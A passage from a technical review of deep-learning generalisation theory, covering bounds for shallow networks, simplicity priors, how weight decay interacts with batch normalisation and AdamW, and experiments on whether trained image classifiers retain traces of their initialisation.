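Nagarajan and Kolter do not rule out that uniform convergence works when training uses weight decay, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this caveat. But an L2 penalty would hardly help in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. The noise parts of the training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other and equally long, so minimising the penalised squared loss gives every example almost the same weight at any λ. The resulting classifier therefore points in almost the same direction as the unpenalised one and makes the same mistakes on the flipped data.

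### Newer bounds for networks with one hidden layer

Later work has tightened the bounds without giving up uniform convergence. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure the distance from the start with a path norm,

Σₖ |aₖ| ‖wₖ − wₖ(0)‖

where aₖ is the trained outgoing weight of hidden unit k. Earlier bounds multiplied the total size of the outgoing weights by the total distance moved. If all 10,000 outgoing weights have the same size and only one hidden unit moves, the path norm is 100 times smaller than that product. Their bound also contains a term for the random features at the start, since the outgoing weights can combine these features to fit data even if no hidden unit moves.

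The bound depends strongly on whether the path norm is measured from zero or from the initial weights. With He initialisation, the ordinary path norm, measured from zero, is about 1.6√m before training, where m is the number of hidden units. For 13,007 examples and inputs of length 1, the corresponding bound is already vacuous at a few hundred hidden units, and it is about 29 at 262,144 units. The path norm of the distance from the initial weights is zero before training.

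Lei and Xie trained networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and slightly narrower ones to distinguish aeroplanes from cars. Their bound was the only one compared that stayed below 1 at every width, including for a network with over 200 million weights. Unlike Dziugaite and Roy's bound, it applies to the trained network without added noise. But a bound below 1 is a weak guarantee for two classes, and training stopped once the training error was under 10%, so the weights had less time to move than in a run that fits every example. The experiments also vary only the width, so they don't show whether the bound falls with more data. Lei and Xie prove a nearly matching lower limit on how well their family of networks can fit random labels, so improving the bound further probably requires more information about the solution than these weight limits provide.

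Liang and colleagues use more information about the data. For gradient descent with large steps, they treat the central part of the input space separately, because stability limits the path norm there. Outside that part, they consider only how much of the data lies there. If the inputs lie on a few k-dimensional balls, the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2k+4)), up to logarithmic factors, however many coordinates the inputs have. This is still slow, since halving the bound for k = 5 takes about 16,000 times as much data.

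### Test error over the course of training

These bounds apply to a network at a given moment, whereas Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, follow the test error through training with an L2 penalty and the squared loss. They consider networks where each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output and one layer is large enough to fit all the data. They prove that, for almost every starting point, the penalised objective falls until the weights are small or training gets close to a global minimum of the empirical risk. The proof assumes that zero weights are a stationary point and that the gradient does not drive the weights to infinity. If the starting weights are larger, the weights can travel farther during training, and the theorem requires smaller steps.

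One analysis divides the input space into cells around the training inputs and splits the test error into three parts. The data error comes from noisy labels and from cells that the training inputs represent poorly. The optimisation error is the remaining training error, reweighted by how common each cell is. The prediction variation error measures how much the learned function oscillates within the cells. This last part keeps falling after the network has fitted its data if the network stays near the global minima for long enough and its layers are approximately homogeneous. Together, these conditions are sufficient for grokking.

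Wang and colleagues bound each part from above, so they can guarantee that the test error improves late in training, but not that it was high before then. Xu, Vardi and Safran prove both for ridge regression, a much simpler model.

### Random networks as a prior over functions

A prior over weights is also a prior over functions, since each setting of the weights computes a function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that this prior is the main reason networks generalise. They measured it on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Such a network has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions it might compute. They sampled up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared.

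The counts fitted a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The measure of simplicity was the Lempel–Ziv complexity of each function's string of 128 outputs, which is low for strings made of repeated patterns. All the common functions were simple. Other measures of complexity gave similar results, and changing the distribution of the weights had little effect.

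This prior gives another PAC-Bayes bound. Let U be the event that a random network classifies all n training examples correctly. If training picks among the networks that fit the data with the prior's own probabilities, then

−ln(1 − e) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

For 10,000 digit images, the bound of 13.4% in the table corresponds to a P(U) of about 10⁻⁶²⁰. If all labellings were equally likely, P(U) would be far smaller, at 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) using the limit of infinite width, where the outputs of a random network follow a Gaussian distribution.

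| Bound | Two-class task | Training examples | Test error | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 600 hidden units | Digits | 55,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Valle Pérez and colleagues, convolutional network | Digits | 10,000 | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Valle Pérez and colleagues, convolutional network | Clothing | 10,000 | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Valle Pérez and colleagues, convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

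The bounds rank the tasks correctly, but they hold only if training really does sample from the prior in this way.

### Does training sample from the prior?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by training the same network up to a million times from different random starts. The task was to separate even from odd digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same 100 test labels. Of about 10³⁰ possible functions, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the training runs and 90% of the prior's probability among functions that fit the data. For a given function, these two shares usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Results were similar for other architectures, data sets and optimisers.

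The agreement is only approximate. Test error averaged 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for samples from the (infinite-width) prior, and the choice of optimiser and batch size shifted the probabilities. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. Their method also cannot compare the probabilities of rare functions, because these never appear in the training runs. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that stochastic gradient descent would behave like a sampler under the demanding condition that its gradient noise had the right strength and were the same in every direction and at every point.

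In linear regression with noise-free answers, gradient flow from a Gaussian start without a penalty gives exactly the same distribution of weights as drawing repeatedly from the Gaussian prior and keeping only the weights that fit the data. The two match because gradient flow doesn't change the part of the weights perpendicular to the training inputs, and this part is independent of the part that the data determine. An L2 penalty removes the perpendicular part, so the distributions no longer match.

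For homogeneous classifiers, the match cannot hold at every initialisation scale α. Rescaling the weights does not change the predicted classes, so the prior over classifiers is the same for every α. But the classifier that training returns can depend on α, as Moroshko and colleagues showed for diagonal networks. The prior may explain most of the generalisation at standard settings, as Mingard and colleagues argue, but it cannot explain differences caused by varying only α.

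### Why a valid bound need not identify the cause

The tightest bound for Dziugaite and Roy's networks, about 3%, comes from held-out images and does not explain why the networks do well. A bound computed from the weights guarantees only that networks with a certain property have a small gap between training and test error. It seems more explanatory because it is tied to a property of the solution, but that property may accompany good generalisation without causing it.

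Distance from the start often gives a better bound than the size of the weights, but it can be the worse quantity to penalise. In the earlier linear regression example with isotropic inputs and a random start, the best penalty on distance from the start left a much higher test error than the best penalty on the size of the weights. A vacuous bound also does not show that the size of the weights is irrelevant, since the proof may be too crude.

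## Evidence on practical optimisers: how normalisation and Adam change what weight decay does

Most of the theorems and bounds so far treat the size of the weights as a property of the function they compute. Many practical networks contain normalisation layers, which break this link. Many are also trained with Adam, under which an L2 penalty and weight decay differ. In both cases λ still affects test error, but partly by changing how fast and how noisily the network learns.

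### Weights whose size does not matter

Batch normalisation takes the input to each unit, subtracts its average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the unit's incoming weights doubles both the input and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The loss is then scale-invariant in these weights: L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. (Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, gives this property only to a whole weight matrix, not to each unit.)

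An L2 penalty therefore cannot simplify the function directly. Halving the weights cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. Repeated halving brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero for every function, whereas in plain ReLU networks the smallest possible penalty depends on the function.

The penalty still matters because it changes the gradient, as van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, explained. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w gives

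∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c

so weights twice as long have a gradient half as large. Only the direction of the weights affects the function, and a step of a given length turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. The two effects multiply. The direction therefore changes as if the weights had length 1 and the step size were

effective learning rate = η/‖w‖²

The effective learning rate of a normalised layer is the learning rate η (the step size) divided by the squared length of the layer's weights. With η = 0.1, it is 0.1 for weights of length 1 but only 0.001 for weights of length 10. Weight decay therefore speeds up learning by shrinking the weights.

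By the same formula, multiplying all the starting weights of a fully normalised network by c has exactly the same effect on its predictions as dividing η by c², provided the network is trained by gradient descent without decay. A larger initialisation scale α therefore only slows training, whereas in a homogeneous network it would enlarge the output.

### The length at which growth and decay balance

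Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives w·∇L(w) = 0. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras every gradient step makes them longer, while decay makes them shorter. Let G be the typical size of the batch gradient for weights of length 1. One step then changes the squared length to about

(1 − 2ηλ)‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

Growth and decay balance when ‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ). At that length, each step turns the weights by ηG/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ) radians, whatever G is. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. (Van Laarhoven prints the effective learning rate at balance as √(η/λ), but his own formulas give √(ηλ), which also fits his conclusion that the best η is proportional to 1/λ.)

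If G stays constant, the gap between ‖w‖⁴ and its balance value shrinks as e^(−4ηλt). With the same η and λ, weights that start at ten times the balance length take about 46,000 steps to come within 20% of it, and their effective learning rate is initially 100 times lower than at balance. Weights that start at a tenth of the balance length take about 2,600 steps. Without weight decay there is no balance, and the effective learning rate eventually falls as 1/√t.

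Van Laarhoven tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a small batch-normalised network. Settings with the same effective learning rate had roughly the same test error. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect, except at very large values.

### Replacing the decay with a matching learning rate

If weight decay works through the effective learning rate, changing that rate in another way should give the same benefit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. They trained a batch-normalised 32-layer residual network (ResNet) without decay on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. After each pass through the data, they rescaled the weights of every normalised layer to the length they had at the same point in a run with decay. Rescaling did not itself change the network's predictions, but it closed almost the entire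 gap in test accuracy between the two runs. Also applying decay to the last layer, which was not normalised, closed the rest.

With stochastic gradient descent, weight decay raised this network's test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Applying it only to the last layer, the only layer where it could directly limit the function, made little difference.

Weight decay also helped networks without normalisation, so the scale-invariance argument cannot explain every case. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, weight decay raised the accuracy of a ResNet from 85.5% to 86.6% without normalisation, and from 86.1% to 90.7% with it. For VGG16, an older convolutional design, the gains were 1.7 points without normalisation and 1.9 points with it.

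### L2 penalty and decoupled decay under Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of the gradient g, and v, of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, Adam with an L2 penalty computes

g = ∇L(w) + λw, then w ← w − η m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty's gradient passes through the averages and the division along with the loss gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed keeping it out:

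g = ∇L(w), then w ← w − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

This method is AdamW. (They wrote the decay without the factor η, but common software includes it.)

Take two weights that both equal 1, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.001. Their loss gradients both fluctuate around zero, with a typical size of 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. The table shows how much the penalty or decay shrinks each weight per step.

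| Typical gradient | Adam with L2 penalty | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

Under the L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient, λw, by √v, where v is a running average of the weight's squared gradients. If one weight's gradients are a hundred times larger than another's, the penalty shrinks it about a hundred times more slowly. AdamW doesn't divide the decay term by √v, so it shrinks both weights at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no choice of λ makes the two methods equivalent unless the optimiser rescales every weight's gradient equally.

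Adam with an L2 penalty and AdamW differ most on a weight that the training data don't affect, like the leftover in linear regression. If one input coordinate is zero in every training example, the only gradient on its weight comes from the penalty, and λ cancels when Adam divides this gradient by its recent size. The weight therefore shrinks at first by about η per step however small λ is, provided that λw is well above ε. AdamW shrinks it much more slowly, by a fraction ηλ per step.

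Decoupling weight decay lowered Adam's test error by about 15% in relative terms in Loshchilov and Hutter's experiments on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) offer an explanation based on how fast each unit's weight vector turns, rather than on simpler functions. They model training as a random walk. Under AdamW, each weight moves by about η per step regardless of the size of its gradient, so for a unit with C incoming weights, ‖w‖² settles at ηC/(2λ). All units then turn at the same rate, proportional to √(ηλ). Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the rate also depends on gradient size, and layers with large gradients turn more slowly. In a ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10, the rates differed about thirtyfold between layers, and accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than with AdamW. Forcing all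 layers to turn at the same rate roughly closed that gap.

Kosson and colleagues also removed weight decay, fixed the length of each unit's weight vector and set its turning rate directly. The table gives some of their results.

| Task | AdamW | No decay | Fixed length, set turning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet (accuracy) | 72.1% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
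| GPT-2, web text (loss) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |

The vision transformer needed some retuning to reach 72.5%. Without it, the accuracy was 71.3%.

### The averaging timescale

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, rewrite the AdamW step as

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ · (−m/(λ(√v + ε)))

This is the rule for an exponential moving average. The weights are an average of recent updates, scaled by 1/λ, and the average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. The starting weights' direct share of the average is about e^(−ηλt), which is 37% after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000. Their indirect influence can last longer, because they affect the early updates, which in turn affect later ones.

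For scale-invariant networks, Wang and Aitchison prove that the predictions throughout training depend on the learning rate η, weight decay λ and initialisation scale α only through ηλ and η/α, if Adam's ε is scaled to match. They expect the influence of η/α to fade, leaving the timescale, which ηλ determines, as the main setting.

Wang and Aitchison's experiments suggest that the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, changes little with the size of the data set. If the best timescale is ten passes, with η = 0.001 and batches of 100, then the best λ is 0.031 for 320,000 images (3,200 steps per pass) and 0.008 for four times as many. They found this pattern in a ResNet and a vision transformer on ImageNet subsets, and in a language model with 124 million weights (using one random seed per setting).

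Increasing the width has the opposite effect. Under μP, the learning rate is inversely proportional to the width, so a fixed λ makes the timescale longer in wider networks. Increasing λ in proportion to the width kept the timescale constant and the best base learning rate nearly the same across widths, whereas the best rate shifted when λ was fixed.

### Weight decay as a control on noise

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) challenge the classical reading most directly in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* They studied image networks trained for many passes over the data and language models trained for about one.

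In one image experiment, researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, using learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25, each with weight decay (λ = 0.01) and without it (λ = 0). After 250 passes, they lowered every learning rate to 0.001 and trained for another 250. The three runs with decay ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised objective, but those with a large initial learning rate had the lowest test errors.

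D'Angelo and colleagues explain this through noise. The classification loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the differences between batch gradients fade with it. Decay stops the growth, so at a large learning rate the loss levels off above zero and the noise persists. They conjecture that the average of the noisy weights then settles near a stationary point of

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J‖²

where σ measures the noise and ‖J‖² is the average squared slope of the outputs with respect to the weights. For a network with one output, ‖J‖² is the average of the tangent kernel K(xᵢ, xᵢ) over the training examples.

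To test this, they trained the ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with nine learning rates and ten values of λ. Runs with the same product ηλ had similar test errors, and ‖J‖ fell as ηλ rose. They report that the best product was about 0.005, with worse results above and below it. But 0.005 is the largest product in the grid they list (0.25 × 0.02), so the claim about larger products is doubtful. The prediction for ‖J‖ held for averaged weights. When they instead lowered the learning rate at the end of training, the ordering of final ‖J‖ across learning rates reversed, which they attribute to the change in the noise.

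The language-model experiments trained GPT-2 with 124 million weights on web text for 50,000 steps. They used AdamW with the weight decay coefficient λ set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Decay lowered the final training loss. The gap between training and validation loss was close to zero with or without decay, so there was no overfitting for decay to prevent.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate at every step so that η/‖w‖, the effective learning rate for AdamW, matched that of a run with decay. In 32-bit arithmetic, this reproduced the whole loss curve. They argue that with a higher effective learning rate, the influence of the starting point fades faster but training is noisier, and that the noise subsides when the learning rate falls late in training. With their schedule, the starting weights' direct contribution to the final weights shrinks to about 19%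 of its original size for λ = 0.1 and 0.7% for λ = 0.3, compared with 100% without decay.

Matching the learning rate failed in bfloat16, where the loss diverged midway through training. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that stores 7 bits of each number's fraction, compared with 23 in 32-bit floats. In a separate test with longer text passages and η = 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while runs with decay stayed stable.

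### Whether this rules out an explicit effect

D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they write "seldom". Their experiments support the weaker claim. The three image runs had the same λ and final norm but different learning rates, so they show that the norm does not determine the test error, but not that it has no effect. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the norm of unnormalised weights while keeping the noise and the effective learning rate fixed.

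Zhang and colleagues' rescaling experiment comes closer to this for normalised layers, and it leaves very little for an explicit effect to explain. The language-model result is just as strong for a single pass through the data, because the matched run used no decay. But a single pass can't show whether decay reduces overfitting. Runs that repeat limited text are a different test, and researchers have used much larger values of λ in them.

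The theorems on diagonal networks also show that the penalty has an explicit effect in some models. In these networks, it turns a dense solution into a sparse one under gradient flow, which has no gradient noise or finite learning rate. The theorems do not contradict the image experiments, because diagonal networks have no normalisation layers.

### Convergence and stability

Later work examined whether decay makes training faster or more stable. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Investigating the Role of Weight Decay in Enhancing Nonconvex SGD* that decay does not improve their bound on the convergence of stochastic gradient descent. In their image experiments, the training loss fell more slowly with more decay, while moderate decay improved test accuracy. D'Angelo and colleagues' language models reached a lower training loss with decay, which does not contradict the proof because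 a worst-case bound does not rule out such a result for particular networks.

Sun and colleagues also prove a benefit for generalisation, which they measure by the gradient of the true risk rather than by test error. With n training examples, their bound improves from order n^(−1/6) to n^(−1/4), provided the weights and the gradient never become nearly parallel. For a million examples, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.03, ignoring constants. But the proof requires λ = 1, while their experiments used values of at most 0.05. Their theory shows no significant advantage for small λ, so it does not explain the improvement they measured.

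In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied how weight decay affects sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss surface in any direction. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In networks trained without decay, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays near that value while the loss oscillates, a state called the edge of stability. Decay slowed this rise in all the networks they tested. In convolutional networks, it also damped the later oscillations.

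In fully connected networks, strong enough weight decay kept the sharpness far below the expected level. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the sharpness settled at about 80 instead of 99.98. Saether and colleagues attribute this to decay pulling the weights towards zero, which can lower the sharpness as fast as the loss gradient raises it. The loss still oscillated, so the networks remained at the edge of stability, and low sharpness alone does not prove that training is stable. The main experiments used the full training set at every step, without the batch noise that D'Angelo and colleagues consider essential. The divergence in bfloat16 is a separate problem caused by low numerical precision.

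### Low-rank weight matrices

Weight decay also tends to lower the rank of weight matrices. For stochastic gradient descent, part of the reason is visible in the formula for a layer's weights after t steps,

W_t = (1 − ηλ)^t W₀ − η Σₛ (1 − ηλ)^(t−s) Gₛ

where Gₛ is the batch gradient at step s. The random start W₀ has full rank and fades only if λ is above zero. In a fully connected layer, each example contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, so a batch of B examples has a gradient of rank at most B. The last 1/(ηλ) or so batches dominate the sum, which limits the effective rank to the order of B/(ηλ). *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) likewise predicts a lower rank for smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay, and finds decay necessary for the effect.

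With B = 4 and ηλ = 0.01, the count is 400, which would restrict the rank of a matrix of width 1,000. With B = 128 and ηλ = 0.00005, it is about 2.6 million, far more than the width of any ordinary layer, so this argument gives no restriction. The penalty can still lower the rank in another way, as it does in matrix factorisation.

In *Towards Better Generalization*, Chen, Yi and Yang (2024) prove that when a ReLU network is trained for long enough with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay, its weight matrices are approximately rank two. They use this to derive tighter generalisation bounds.

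The link between low rank and test error is weaker. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* reports that low rank is not crucial for good generalisation but goes with slightly better performance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, very roughly, a lower rank accompanies a smaller gap between training and validation performance, until too much decay makes the weights and the performance collapse. Changing λ also changes the effective learning rate and the noise, so a correlation across values of λ cannot show that the lower rank caused the improvement. A cleaner test, based on Zhang and colleagues' method, would match the effective learning rate without decay, then check whether the rank still falls and whether the test error falls with it.

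## Experiments on image classifiers: when the start still shows in the trained network

No one has yet proved which solution a normalised network reaches when trained on noisy batches. The evidence comes from experiments that train the same network repeatedly, changing the labels, the penalty or the starting weights. Most of them use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes.

### Fitting random labels

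In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested a common explanation for the success of large networks, that their architecture or penalty limited what they could fit. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. A convolutional network with 1.6 million weights fitted all of these labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about 1.3 million random labels from 1,000 classes.

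Trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels without a penalty, the small network had a test accuracy of 85.75%. The architecture, the number of weights and the optimiser were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference on their own. This rules out several standard explanations:

- The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity both measure how well a family of networks can fit arbitrary labels. For these networks the Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1, which makes the resulting bound vacuous.
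- Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case. It does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for true and random ones.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if the networks could effectively compute only simple functions, their training error on the random labels would have been high.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off weight decay and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images). The table shows the test accuracies.

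| Network and data | Both | Augmentation only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.05% | 89.31% | 86.03% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.22% | 79.66% | 77.36% | 76.07% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 77.84% | 72.95% | 67.18% | 59.80% |

Weight decay made little difference on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet without augmentation, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, together added 7.4 percentage points of accuracy. With none of the three, the ImageNet network was still right 60% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. The small Inception network could fit random labels even with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error.

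Two years earlier, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* had reported a similar result with 5% of the labels randomised. Test error kept falling as the networks grew past the size needed to fit the data, and weight decay improved it only slightly.

All these networks started from ordinary random weights. The experiments show that training from such weights can find a good solution without a penalty, but they do not show what happens from other starting points.

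### Starting from a network trained on random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) deliberately chose a bad start in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and labelled every copy at random. After a network had fitted these labels, they trained it on the original images with the true labels. The table gives the test accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Every run reached a training accuracy of practically 100%.

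| Added to plain stochastic gradient descent | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The L2 penalty raised accuracy by 2.5 points from a random start and by 27 points from the bad one. An experimenter who used only random starts would therefore underestimate how much the penalty can help. The results from the bad start varied, however, and accuracy with the penalty had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across five runs.

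Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that explicit regularisation matters far more than people had thought. But momentum, which is not a penalty, closed almost the whole gap on its own. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, it effectively makes the steps about ten times longer, and longer steps can apparently also move a network away from a bad start.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, divided by the length of the final weight vector. Plain training from the bad start gave a ratio of 0.2, so the weights turned by at most 12 degrees. The full recipe gave a ratio of 12.4, which they interpreted as an escape to a distant solution. But this ratio mostly reflects shrinkage, because it requires the starting weights to be at least 11.4 times as long as the final ones. Shrinking the weights of a batch-normalised network hardly changes the function by itself, so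 we cannot infer from the ratio how far the function moved.

Ramasinghe, Mac Donald and colleagues found the same kind of damage in nine architectures trained without data augmentation (*How Much does Initialization Affect Generalization?*, 2023). On CIFAR-10, pretraining on random labels lowered the test accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet from 87.2% to 62.7%, and that of ConvMixer, a newer convolutional design, from 86.7% to 49.3%. DenseNet's accuracy fell by only six percentage points. All the networks fitted the true training labels perfectly.

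Ramasinghe and colleagues explain this in terms of frequencies. Any function on a bounded region is a mixture of waves, and one that oscillates rapidly between the training points contains strong high-frequency waves. They prove that gradient flow changes sufficiently high frequencies arbitrarily slowly in any differentiable model, so high frequencies present at the start should survive training.

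The theorem does not say how high a frequency must be for the result to hold. The lemma behind it also implies that the starting function has arbitrarily little content at sufficiently high frequencies, so the theorem alone cannot show that anything harmful survives. The experiments on curves give more direct evidence. A ReLU network pretrained on a fast sine wave and then trained on a few points from a slow one fitted the points but kept the fast oscillation between them. Networks with bell-shaped activations behaved this way even from a standard random start, and smaller starting weights removed the oscillation.

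Ramasinghe and colleagues also tested whether any wrong labels would do the same damage in image classification. They pretrained on swapped labels, apparently a fixed renaming of the classes, and then trained on the correct ones. The 18-layer ResNet reached 82.9% accuracy, about the same as from a random start, compared with 69.0% after pretraining on random labels. Having to unlearn wrong answers is therefore not enough to cause the damage. The researchers acknowledge that pretraining on random labels may do other harm besides adding high frequencies.

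### Starting from a network trained on half the data

An initialisation can harm generalisation even if it comes from training on correct labels. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks to convergence on half of the training data, then continued training on all of it. They compared these warm-started networks with networks trained on all the data from a random initialisation, using a learning rate of 0.001.

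| Model, CIFAR-10 | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, plain SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer ResNet, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The difference for logistic regression is within the noise. Its loss is convex, and it has few enough weights that the data largely determine the solution. For the ResNet, a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to lower the final accuracy.

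Ash and Adams then tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size in each phase. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from. These networks did well by overwriting what they had learned in the first phase, so they took about as long to train as the fresh ones.

An L2 penalty reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. At a learning rate of 0.001, even λ = 0.01 takes about 100,000 steps, or nearly 400 passes through the training set, to shrink the leftover from initialisation in a linear model to 37% of its original size. Training may have been too short for the penalty to take full effect.

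Their own remedy is to multiply all the weights by a factor between 0 and 1 before the new data arrive, then add a little noise. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, the shrinking leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the predictions less confident. The gradients from new images are much larger than those from familiar ones before shrinking, and closer in size afterwards. The remedy closed the accuracy gap while keeping much of the time saved. Stronger shrinking tended to improve accuracy but lengthen training.

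### Changing only the initialisation scale

Pretraining changes many properties of the weights at once. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) changed only the initialisation scale. They drew each weight with a standard deviation of α divided by the square root of the unit's number of inputs, so He initialisation corresponds to α ≈ 1.4.

They define initialisation memory as the difference between the highest and the lowest mean test accuracy across the scales tested:

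memory = max_α (mean accuracy) − min_α (mean accuracy)

The accuracy is the mean over random seeds, measured at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The result therefore describes the whole training procedure, including how the experimenter picks the checkpoint.

The main grid used a nine-layer batch-normalised ResNet on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. It covered 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs. Each run lasted 300 passes over the training data, with no augmentation and a learning rate that fell from 0.001 along a cosine curve. The optimisers included Muon, which makes the update of each weight matrix about equally large in all directions.

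| Optimiser | Memory at batch size 128 (points) |
|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 26.5 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Muon | 4.0 |

With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), test accuracy fell from 85.0% at α = 0.1 to 58.6% at α = 2.5, although training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale. At the ordinary scale α = 1, test accuracy was only 67.5%. The gap was also present after all 300 passes, when validation accuracy was 85.6% at the smallest scale and 61.2% at the largest, so the choice of checkpoint did not cause it. The final length of the weights also increased with their initial length under plain SGD, whereas under the other three optimisers it ended in a common range. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so weight decay cannot explain why the effect of the initial scale disappeared under Adam.

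The prior over functions given by random weights cannot explain this difference, because batch normalisation makes it almost the same at every α.

More training did not help. Das and colleagues ran plain SGD for 5,000 passes at a constant learning rate of 0.001, with a single seed, and the memory was still 21.9 points at batch size 16 and about 26 at batch size 128. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 for the usual 300 passes lowered the memory from 22.8 to 9.7 points at batch size 16, but only to 23.8 at batch size 128. Adding an L2 penalty with λ = 0.01 at this rate reduced it to 0.3 points at both batch sizes.

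In deeper networks, the spread mostly reflects a failure to fit the training data from a large start. A 56-layer ResNet had a memory of 24.2 points under plain SGD at batch size 128, but at α = 2.5 it reached only 61% accuracy on its training data. The nine-layer network fitted its training data from a large start but generalised badly.

### Three clocks

Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on three running totals, which they call clocks, and not on the number of passes. For batch size B and learning rate ηₖ at step k, they are

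- **batch noise:** (1/B) Σ ηₖ²
- **L2 penalty:** λ Σ ηₖ
- **adaptive rescaling, as in Adam:** Σ ηₖ

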